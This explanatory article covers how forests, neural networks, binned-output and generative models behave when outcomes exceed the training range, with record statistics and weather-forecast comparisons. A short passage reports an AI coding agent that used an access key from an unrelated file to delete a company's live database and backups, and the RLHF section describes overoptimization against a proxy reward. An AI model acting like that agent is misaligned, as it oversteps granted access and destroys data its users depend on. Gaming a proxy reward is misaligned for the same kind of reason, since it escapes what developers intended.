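# How learned models behave when outcomes exceed anything in their training data

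## What it means for an outcome to exceed the training data

A learned model is a function whose parameters a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of recorded examples. Weather services use such models to forecast temperatures, insurers to estimate claims, and AI developers to score chatbot answers. The training range of a quantity is the span between its smallest and largest values in the examples. Extrapolation is prediction where the input, the target (the number the model should output) or both lie outside the training range. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews the subject and reports that, in many fields, flexible models such as neural networks predict well where training examples are dense and behave arbitrarily where there are none.

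### Predictors and losses

A predictor f takes an input x, such as today's pressure and humidity, and outputs a number f(x), such as a prediction of tomorrow's highest temperature. Training uses a loss function to measure the error between f(x) and the target y, and adjusts f to make the average loss over the training examples small. The loss function determines which feature of the outcomes the predictor estimates.

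The usual loss for numerical targets is the squared error, (y − f(x))². Suppose that different outcomes Y can follow the same input x, and that the predictor must give a single answer a. The average cost then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − a)²

Here E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The variance does not depend on a, so the expected squared error is smallest when a equals E[Y | x], the conditional mean, which is the average outcome among cases with that input. If an input leads to a loss of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 1,000 in the remaining case, the best prediction under squared error is 19.9. That is far too low for the case with the large loss, but the predictor has not malfunctioned, because the average of unequal values is always below the largest of them.

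Training with absolute error leads the model to predict the median instead, which is 10 in this example. Other losses lead it to predict a chosen quantile, the value that a stated share of outcomes stays below. For the 0.99 quantile, the loss is 0.99 per unit when the prediction is too low and 0.01 per unit when it is too high, which pushes the prediction up until about one outcome in a hundred exceeds it. This works only when enough training examples lie above the quantile. Among 1,000 examples, an average of ten will lie above the 0.99 quantile but only 0.1 above the 0.9999 quantile. Engelke and colleagues explain that ordinary quantile regression fails at such levels.

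### Inputs, targets and consequences

An input can lie outside the range of the training data. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to apply the results of an adults-only drug trial to infants. Age is an input here, and infants are far younger than anyone in the trial. Their response to the drug may be ordinary in size, but the trial contains no data linking their age to any response.

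A target can lie beyond the training range even when each input resembles the training data. In the summer of 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America killed hundreds of people, and wildfires almost entirely destroyed the Canadian village of Lytton. *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather* (Fischer, 2025) shows that the region's five-day average temperature reached a new record that year. A model fitted to the region's earlier summers would have had no target that high in its training data.

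An action can also cause a greater loss than any on record. A system that acts helps bring about the outcome, whereas a forecaster's error does not change the weather. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Cursor, an AI coding agent, ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. By the founder's account, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the company's live database and its backups. The cloud provider later restored the data, so the deletion was not irreversible. But one could not estimate the damage from such a deletion using a log of routine tasks in which the worst entry is a broken test build.

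"Beyond the data" can mean outside the support of a distribution, which is roughly the set of values it can produce, or outside the range of a particular sample. Pfister and Bühlmann reserve the word extrapolation for inputs outside the support. Engelke and colleagues consider this too restrictive for practice, because a possible value can still exceed everything in a sample. For example, waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour have no upper limit. The longest of 1,000 such waits is on average about seven and a half hours, so a ten-hour wait, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 22,000, is inside the support but usually outside the training range. Recording more waits will eventually produce a ten-hour one, but more data will never include a value outside the support, such as an infant's age in a study that recruits only adults.

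### How often to expect a new record

Values beyond the largest one in the sample are a normal occurrence. Suppose that n past outcomes and m future outcomes come independently from one unchanging continuous distribution. Continuity rules out ties, so exactly one of the n + m values is the largest, and each is equally likely to be that one. The chance that it falls among the future outcomes is therefore

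m / (n + m)

Krug gives this symmetry argument in *Records in a changing world* and notes that it does not depend on the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 past cases and 9,000 future ones, the chance of at least one new record is 90 per cent. For a system tested on 1,000 cases and then run on a million, the same argument gives a chance of 99.9 per cent.

The nth value in a sequence is a record with probability 1/n, so the chance that a single new observation sets a record is small and keeps shrinking. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) adds up these chances to get about 5.2 expected records in 100 observations, 7.5 in 1,000 and 9.8 in 10,000. The 9,000 future cases in the example should therefore bring a little over two new records. After n observations, the chance of seeing no new record in the next m is n/(n + m). This falls so slowly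 as m grows that the average wait for a new record is infinite, and Krug concludes that records are predictable only with hindsight.

The calculation also doesn't give the size of the new record, which does depend on the shape of the distribution. Fischer and colleagues show that the margin by which each record beats the last shrinks only for distributions with a finite upper limit. The typical margin stays constant for an exponential distribution and tends to grow for power-law distributions, whose largest values thin out more slowly.

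Drift changes the 90 per cent figure. If outcomes rise by a fixed amount at each step, the record rate levels off at a constant instead of falling towards zero, a result that Krug reviews. For the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the constant is 1 − e^(−c/b), where c is the drift per step and b is the width of the distribution. A drift of one hundredth of the width keeps the rate at about 1 per cent, so 9,000 future cases bring about 90 records. The number of records also rises if the distribution widens over time, even if its centre stays fixed, and falls if the distribution narrows or drifts downwards.

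Temperatures show the size of the effect. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ and a small trend ν per year, Fischer and colleagues give the approximate record probability in year n as

1/n + 0.48 · (ν/σ) · √ln(n²/8π)

A trend of one fiftieth of a standard deviation per year raises the probability of a new record in year 75 from 1.3 to about 3.6 per cent. Observed all-time daily heat records on land were about 4.1 times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would be in an unchanging climate, and by Fischer's figures the ratio reached 6.2 in 2024. The Pacific Northwest has set 14 records for five-day heat in 75 years, compared with about five expected under the 1/n rule. For a changing process, m/(n + m) is therefore a baseline, which is too low if the outcomes are drifting upwards.

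### Why every method rests on an assumption

If a predictor fits its training data well, it will fit them equally well after we change its outputs only at inputs where there are no data. Its errors on test cases from the same region as the data will also stay the same. The old and new predictors can disagree by any amount elsewhere, and no calculation on the data will show which is better. Pfister and Bühlmann state formally that the distribution of the data determines the conditional mean on the support but not elsewhere. Target values larger than any observed pose the same problem, because a thousand outcomes are compatible both with a distribution that stops just above the largest of them and with one that has no upper limit.

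Something from outside the data has to fill the gap. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the candidates into three families:

- parametric assumptions, for example that a straight line holds everywhere;
- constraints on the function, for example that it always rises or that it repeats;
- mechanistic assumptions, for example a law of physics.

Modelers often don't deliberately choose what to assume about the function beyond the training data. For example, using an ensemble of decision trees means assuming that the function is constant there.

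One proposal is to assume that the function's slope outside the observed region stays within the range of slopes found inside it. Suppose that the data cover inputs from 0 to 10, that the function equals 25 at 10, and that its slope inside the region varies between 1 and 3. The function must then lie between 30 and 40 at an input of 15, and between 35 and 55 at 20. The interval widens with distance from the data, which seems appropriate. It is still only as reliable as the assumption, and a function that turns sharply just past 10 will fall outside it.

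Most regression methods assume that noise is added to the function's output, y = g(x) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen's *Engression* (2023) instead assumes that noise is added to the input, y = g(x + noise). An observation at the edge of the training range then gives information about g slightly beyond it, because the noise sometimes pushes the function's input past the edge. Under this assumption, the method recovers g up to a distance beyond the edge that depends on the noise level, while the error of ordinary absolute-error regression grows in proportion to the distance from the edge. If the noise is in fact added to the output, there is no reason to expect this advantage. Extreme value theory instead assumes that the amounts by which the largest outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

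### Light, heavy and power-law tails

The tail of a distribution holds its rare, largest values, and is classified by how fast the probability P(X > x) shrinks as x grows. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one for which e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t above zero. A power-law tail is a particularly heavy one, in which P(X > x) falls roughly as x^(−1/γ). The shape parameter γ is below zero for a tail that ends at a finite point, zero for one that falls off roughly exponentially, and above zero for a power law.

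Two literatures use "heavy-tailed" differently. Engelke and colleagues, like much of extreme value theory, call a tail heavy only when γ is above zero and light when γ is zero. Kwa and colleagues, who study the training of AI systems, use the broader definition. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, has a γ of zero, so it is light-tailed under the first definition but heavy-tailed under the second.

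| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | γ | Narrow usage | Broad usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10^434 | 0 | light | light |
| Lognormal, logarithm with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 400 billion | 0 | light | heavy |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x^(−2) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | heavy | heavy |

The lognormal and the power law are hard to tell apart at 10 but differ by a factor of several hundred thousand at 1,000. A sample that stops near 10 would contain little evidence of this difference. Below, "heavy-tailed" has the broad meaning, and "power-law tail" means that γ is above zero.

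### Training from human feedback

Tails matter for AI systems partly because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The base policy is the starting point, usually a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers use people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, a better measure of quality that is too expensive or too difficult to measure at every step. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The record calculation above does not apply here because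 it assumes an unchanging distribution. Training deliberately shifts the policy's responses towards high scores, so some can be expected to score higher than any response in the comparison data.

To limit the shift, developers commonly subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy P and a base policy Q it is

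KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all responses x and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the divergence, as Kwa and colleagues set out, and a larger β holds the policy closer to its base. Because each logarithm counts only in proportion to P(x), a large change to a rare response can cost little. If the base policy gives some response once in a million times and the new policy gives it once in a hundred, with everything else in its old proportions, the response has become ten thousand times more common and the divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

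## How different kinds of predictor extrapolate

A predictor returns a number even for cases far outside its training range, and the model's design largely determines that number. Some designs cap the output, while the rest return whatever value the fitted function gives beyond the training data.

### Models that average past targets

A regression tree splits the inputs into regions with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 9.55. In each region it predicts the average target of the training examples there. A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) writes the result as

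f(x) = w₁(x)·Y₁ + w₂(x)·Y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·Yₙ

where the Y's are the training targets, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Such an average can't exceed the largest target in it, so a forest's predictions always stay within the training range.

Suppose a regression tree is fitted to y = 2x on 101 examples, at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, with at least five examples in each region. The tree makes its cuts only between training inputs, so its last region has no upper edge. If that region holds the examples from 9.6 to 10, their targets run from 19.2 to 20 and average 19.6. The tree then predicts 19.6 at x = 15, where the true value is 30, and still predicts 19.6 at x = 1,000. Smaller regions hardly help. In a random forest whose trees have one example per region, a tree predicts 20 at x = 15 if its resample of the training data includes the example at x = 10, and slightly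 less if it doesn't, which happens for about 37 per cent of trees. The forest's prediction is then about 19.9. A nearest-neighbour model that averages the five closest examples predicts 19.6, because they are the same five examples as in the first tree's last region.

Linear regression beat a random forest at predicting corn yields in Iowa, where some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* attributes the forest's failure partly to the ceiling on its predictions. In the simulations of *Progression* (2024), a standard forest did worst of four methods in every test outside the range of the training data. A variant that fits a straight line within each neighbourhood did much better because it extends the line beyond that range.

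Unlike the trees in a forest, each new boosted tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left, and the model adds the outputs of all the trees together. This sum can exceed the largest training target, although *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists boosted trees among the models that cannot exceed it. Suppose the target is 0 when two inputs are both 0, and 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Boosting can learn to add 1 for each input that equals 1, and it then predicts 2 when both are 1, a combination missing from the data. The prediction still stays constant when any single input moves beyond its training range, so on y = 2x it stays near 20, as a forest's does.

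### Outputs chosen from a fixed list of values

Some models predict a number by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of bins. Chronos, a time-series forecaster that Amazon researchers introduced in *Chronos* (2024), first divides a series by its scale s, the average absolute value of its history. It then converts each value to one of a finite set of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. In the original version, the tokens cover values from −15s to 15s. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains that any value outside this range goes into an end bin, and the model converts it back to the centre of that bin. If a shop sells 100 items on an average day, Chronos cannot forecast a day with more than about 1,500 sales, and it would treat a past day with 4,000 sales as one with 1,500.

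This ceiling depends on the average of the series, so it can be far above the largest past value or below it. For example, a series that is 0 except for a spike of 1 at every twentieth step has a scale of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.75, so Chronos cannot represent even the spikes in its input. *Chronos* describes this limitation and suggests a different normalisation for some series. A language model that writes numbers digit by digit has no such ceiling, because it can always add another digit.

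TabPFN, a neural network for tables, also uses bins. Its developers pretrained it on many synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the targets of new rows without further fitting. *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the output as a set of probabilities q₁, …, q_K over K bins with centres c₁, …, c_K. The average of this distribution is q₁c₁ + … + q_Kc_K, which cannot exceed the largest centre.

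Training can also limit a model's predictions, even when its output format allows larger values. *From Tables to Time* (2025) applied the second version of TabPFN to forecasting and found that its predictions stayed within or close to the range of the observed targets, even when the series was trending upwards. The paper attributes this to pretraining, where each exercise randomly splits a synthetic table into known and unknown rows, so the unknown targets seldom lie outside the range of the known ones. AI weather models also have soft limits of this kind.

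In reinforcement learning, a value head is the part of a network that estimates total future reward. A categorical value head assigns probabilities to a list of possible totals and outputs the average of those totals, weighted by probability. If the list runs from −10 to 10, the estimate for a situation worth 50 cannot exceed 10. More data will not help, because training has to treat a total of 50 as 10.

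A sigmoid head computes M/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's internal score and M is a maximum that the developer chooses. As z rises, the prediction approaches M smoothly but never reaches it. With M = 100, a prediction of 99 needs a score of about 4.6, and a prediction of 99.9 needs about 6.9. If the developer sets M to the largest target in the training data, the model can't predict anything above the training range.

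Rescaling the targets can greatly raise the highest value a model can predict. The symlog function replaces a value y with sign(y)·ln(1 + |y|), which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. Bins from −20 to 20 on this scale cover original values from about −485 million to 485 million. But if no training target falls in a bin, every training example pushes that bin's score down, so the model learns to give it almost no probability on inputs like those in the data.

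Compression also changes what a model estimates when it minimises squared error. In the earlier example of a rare loss of 1,000 among losses of 10, the ordinary average is 19.9. On the symlog scale, the model's best prediction is the average of the compressed values, which converts back to about 10.5. Compression therefore covers a wider range of values but gives the large loss less weight in the prediction.

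### Generators that run on Gaussian noise

Some models simulate outcomes instead of predicting one number. A generator G takes random noise Z and turns it into a simulated outcome G(Z). Suppose that the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that |G(z) − G(0)| ≤ L·|z|. An output beyond x then requires noise beyond a proportionate distance:

P(|G(Z)| > x) ≤ P(|Z| > (x − |G(0)|)/L)

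For Gaussian noise, the right-hand side falls roughly as e^(−x²/2L²), which is faster than any power of x. With L = 10 and G(0) = 0, the probability of an output beyond 100 is at most 1.5 × 10^(−23), compared with 1 in 10,000 under a power law with P(X > x) = x^(−2). A larger L makes this rapid fall begin at a larger x but cannot prevent it. The generator may therefore match a power-law sample closely throughout the training range and still produce almost nothing far beyond it.

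The condition holds for any network built from the piecewise-linear units described below, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces, each with a finite slope. The exponential function does not meet the condition because its slope grows without limit, but e^Z is lognormal and so still has no power-law tail.

Engelke and colleagues review theorems of this kind for generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real data. Each simulated quantity is bounded if the generator's input noise is uniform, and light-tailed if it is Gaussian. One remedy is to use power-law noise, since stretching such noise by a constant factor leaves its shape parameter unchanged. This improves the tails of single quantities, but it only partly improves how several quantities become extreme together. Engelke and colleagues also report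 that standard generators of this type produce joint extremes in only a finite number of directions. If such a generator simulated floods on two rivers, the ratio between the two flood levels in the most extreme cases would take only a finite number of values.

### Linear continuation in ReLU networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias term, and applies an activation function to the result, z. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses the activation function max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces. A ray leading away from the training data eventually enters the last piece it will cross, and the network's output along the ray follows a straight line from there on.

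This simple argument doesn't say how soon the line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a sharper result. Start at the point tv, which lies at distance t along a direction v from the origin, and move a further h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in output per unit of h approaches a constant:

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v

The difference from β_v drops below any given ε once t is of order 1/ε, so reducing the difference tenfold means going about ten times as far out. The slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction, and the theorem does not relate it to the slope of the true function.

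The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to more layers. Ordinary finite networks behave similarly. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the data, the lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the predictions became close to linear almost at the edge of the training range.

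The standard example is y = x². Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on it for inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has slope 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network that has fitted it well continues roughly along 6x − 9. The shortfall is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

At x = 6 the line gives 27 and the curve 36. At x = 10 they give 51 and 100. Unlike a forest, the network can predict values above its largest training target, 9, but it continues at the slope it had at the edge of the data. It will therefore underpredict a loss that accelerates with its cause, and overpredict if the true function flattens out. For example, a network that continued √x from x = 9 along its tangent would predict 7.5 at x = 36, where the true value is 6.

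In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) trained a network of eight ReLU units on x² between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, its output was visibly a straight line. They also trained 100 such networks on resampled data and used the band containing 68 per cent of the predictions as an error bar. The band widened quickly past x = 1, but it contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25. In a larger test on nuclear binding energies, the predictions for isotopes heavier than those in the training data depended strongly on the network's random starting weights.

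A straight line is the right answer if the true function is linear. For that case, Xu and colleagues proved that in their idealised setting the network converges to the true function as data accumulate, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With y = 2x and inputs from −10 to 10, the prediction at 15 approaches 30, whereas the forest's stayed below 20. Their trained networks made much larger errors, even on linear targets, when one input never varied in training or was always positive. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise reports much smaller extrapolation errors for ReLU networks on linear functions than on quadratic or cubic ones.

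### Other activation functions

Large language models commonly use smoother activations, such as GELU. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises almost linearly on the other. In a network of 64 GELU units that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x², 34 units rose to the right and 30 to the left, so the output grew on both sides. It reached about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks with different widths and starting weights, 14 grew linearly in both directions. The exception, which had fitted the data poorly, levelled off on the left.

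Sigmoid and tanh units are flat on both sides, so networks built from them must level off. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that for a single input the approach is exponential. Past the upper edge b of the data,

|f(x) − f₊| ≤ C·e^(−κ(x − b))

where the limit f₊ and the constants C and κ depend on the fitted weights. Because the theorem doesn't fix κ, it doesn't say how far past the data the levelling happens. The limit need not resemble any value in the data either. When Rocha and colleagues fitted a network with sigmoid units to x² between −3 and 3, its output rose past the largest training target of 9 and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

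### Why networks fail to continue physical laws

Dakhmouche and Gorji use this result to explain why physical laws extrapolate and networks don't. The Navier–Stokes equation, for example, describes both smooth and turbulent fluid flow, while a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. The function that a tanh or sigmoid network computes also satisfies a differential equation. But that equation has constant solutions, which depend heavily on the training data, and the network's output approaches a constant away from the data. They attribute the problem to a lack of variety in the network's building blocks, which are many copies of one kind of function.

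Their proposed remedy combines subnetworks of different depths. In small tests, it cut the squared extrapolation error on a sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. A sum of sigmoid networks still levels off, so the remedy can improve predictions near the data but cannot make the network follow a growing or oscillating function indefinitely.

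Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a network extrapolates correctly if its architecture can represent the true function exactly and the data are sufficient to identify that function. A ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the corner of |x| continues the function with almost no error, because |x| is made of two straight pieces, which the network can represent exactly. The same network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not continue the pattern if the data cover only three of them.

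Adding the right operation to a model can therefore greatly improve its extrapolation, although in each of the following cases the designer had to know the form of the answer. Pastore and Carnini's network followed the parabola far better between 1 and 2 after they supplied x² as a second input. Wu and colleagues prove that networks whose layers multiply each other's outputs extrapolate as polynomials, up to a degree set by the number of multiplications. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a squaring function, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer network failed because repeated squaring produces higher-degree polynomials.

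The training data may not be enough to determine how the target behaves outside the range they cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates it. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than about 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the training data come only from the first range and their noise is larger than the difference there, no test on cases from that range can tell the two functions apart. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for deep networks outside the training domain, but it assumes that the target is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. How far the guarantee reaches depends on how smooth the target is.

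### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Networks that process images and text often show a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards one constant value. It is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the model could not see its input:

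f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Under squared error, the constant prediction that minimizes training loss is the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets, which covered objects, animals, skin lesions and faces, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the network's outputs lay to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

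This happens because training makes a layer's weights sensitive mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. Features are the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer's weights respond to them less. The signal from the input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and what remains in the later layers comes mostly from the bias terms, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

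They also analysed a simplified ReLU network with a bias term in its last layer. After training, that bias depends only on the labels of the examples that are hardest for the network to separate. It matches the optimal constant solution if those labels occur in the same proportions as in the whole training set, which is not guaranteed.

Some unfamiliar inputs do not produce reversion. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary images of handwritten digits and moved the outputs away from the constant. The alterations probably push the features in the directions to which the weights are most sensitive. The same thing happened when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to photographs of faces. A network that estimated age predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had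 learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs did produce reversion. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when reversion will occur.

When a classifier reverts, its output usually spreads over many classes, which looks like uncertainty. A regression model trained with squared error reverts by predicting an average. In the example with losses of 10 and 1,000, a model that reverts will predict a loss near 19.9 for an input unlike any in its data, whether the true loss is 10 or 100,000, and nothing in its output will indicate uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible, middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme one.

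A model that predicts a spread as well as an average gives some warning, because the predicted spread also reverts to the spread across all cases, which is usually wider than the spread for one kind of case. In this example, the standard deviation would be about 98. But a loss of 100,000 is about a thousand standard deviations above the average, so the wider forecast still rules it out.

Whether it is safe for predictions to revert to the training average on unfamiliar inputs depends on what that average is. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming the class of an image, which was 1 for the right class out of ten and −4 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned 0. The average reward for naming any given class was −3.5, so reversion made abstaining look best on unfamiliar images. Developers can use this effect deliberately. If a model is trained on a log of mostly harmless actions,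 the average outcome is mild, so reversion would make an unfamiliar action look mild too.

### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Xu and colleagues found linear extrapolation and Kang and colleagues found constant predictions, but they studied different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues keep the direction of the input fixed and increase its length. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every feature and the output by 10. Kang and colleagues mostly change the content of the input but keep its size in the usual range. For example, a sketch of a dog has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of one, but the two produce features in different directions.

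One network can therefore show both patterns. For example, a ReLU network that estimates age from photographs and has no normalisation layers may give a near-average age for a heavily blurred face. But if the pixel values of a normal photograph were multiplied by ever larger factors, its output would eventually change linearly with the factor. Models for tables with a few numerical columns are more likely to encounter such large inputs, because a single column such as rainfall or transaction size can rise to many times its largest training value.

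Normalisation layers change how a network extrapolates to large inputs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of the input's size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training datasets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their tests on small finite networks, a standard ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the versions with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

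The finite bound differs from the training range, and a prediction within it can still be far too low or too high. Levelling off helped when Ziomek and colleagues trained models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50 per cent of the variation in the target, compared with 31 per cent for the standard network and 27 per cent for boosted trees. The standard network would have had the advantage if the true relation had kept rising in a straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that bounded predictions are correct.

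Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns in a similar way. They limit their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation, and attribute constant outputs to normalisation layers, bounded output formats and high-dimensional inputs. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking features in networks without normalisation, so normalisation cannot be the whole cause of reversion. Many transformers normalise their features just before the output layer, which gives the features a fixed overall size, so with fixed weights the output cannot grow indefinitely. Rocha and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the unbounded growth of GELU networks applies directly to current transformers.

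### A test with targets above the training range

The experiments on large and unfamiliar inputs don't cover the important case in which the inputs are ordinary and only the outcome is a record. Kang and colleagues note that their measure of reversion is informative only if the test sets have roughly the same distribution of targets. Cheng and colleagues come closer to testing this case. They turned 100 school-level word problems into tables, with the quantities in each problem as inputs and the computed answer as the target, and held out the 20 per cent of rows with the largest answers. With 102 training rows per table, 96 per cent of the held-out answers were larger than every training answer, while 82 per cent of the held-out rows had all their main inputs within the training range.

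The table gives the share of held-out answers that each method got exactly right after rounding, and the median R² over the 100 problems. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the held-out answers, and negative for anything worse.

| Method | Exact answers | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the largest training answer | 3.9% | −1.67 |
| Random forest | 0.0% | −4.30 |
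| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.1% | −4.03 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 0.3% | −4.35 |
| TabM (neural network) | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2 | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (language model) | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| PySR (formula search) | 76.1% | 1.00 |

The forest did worse than repeating the largest training outcome, because it averages that outcome with smaller ones. RealMLP can predict above the largest training outcome but still did no better, so this ability helps little by itself. TabPFN v2.5 is the only one of the nine tabular models in the study with a positive median. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) describes its output as a distribution over bins, like that of earlier versions. TabPFN v2.5's better result therefore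 fits the view in *From Tables to Time* that pretraining, more than the bins, had kept TabPFN v2's predictions near the observed range.

PySR searches for a formula made of basic arithmetic operations. In 72 of the 100 problems, it found one that answered every held-out row correctly. These tables suit PySR unusually well because a fixed program generated every answer without noise. The language model answered every held-out row correctly in 32 problems. In most of the others it answered none correctly, which is why its median R² was negative even though many of its answers were exact.

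Extra data mostly improved predictions inside the training range. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the tables from 128 rows to 2,048, TabPFN v2.5 gained 22.5 percentage points on randomly chosen test rows but only 0.4 points on the rows with the largest answers. TabM followed the trend better with more rows. Its median R² on the largest answers rose to 0.46, but it still got fewer than 4 per cent of them exactly right.

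## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of models facing outcomes beyond their training range. AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of past global weather that researchers reconstructed from observations and a physical model, and their forecasts can be checked against the weather of each later day. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion, so they provide a comparison that does not depend on past extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two approaches. AI models mostly did better on temperature extremes within the training range and on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Physics-based models did better on record-breaking events, though only a handful of the studies examined these.

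### Records set in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on records across the world's land, excluding Antarctica, using a grid of 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events. Some records are also not extreme for their location over the whole year, since a record-warm January day is often cooler than an ordinary day in July.

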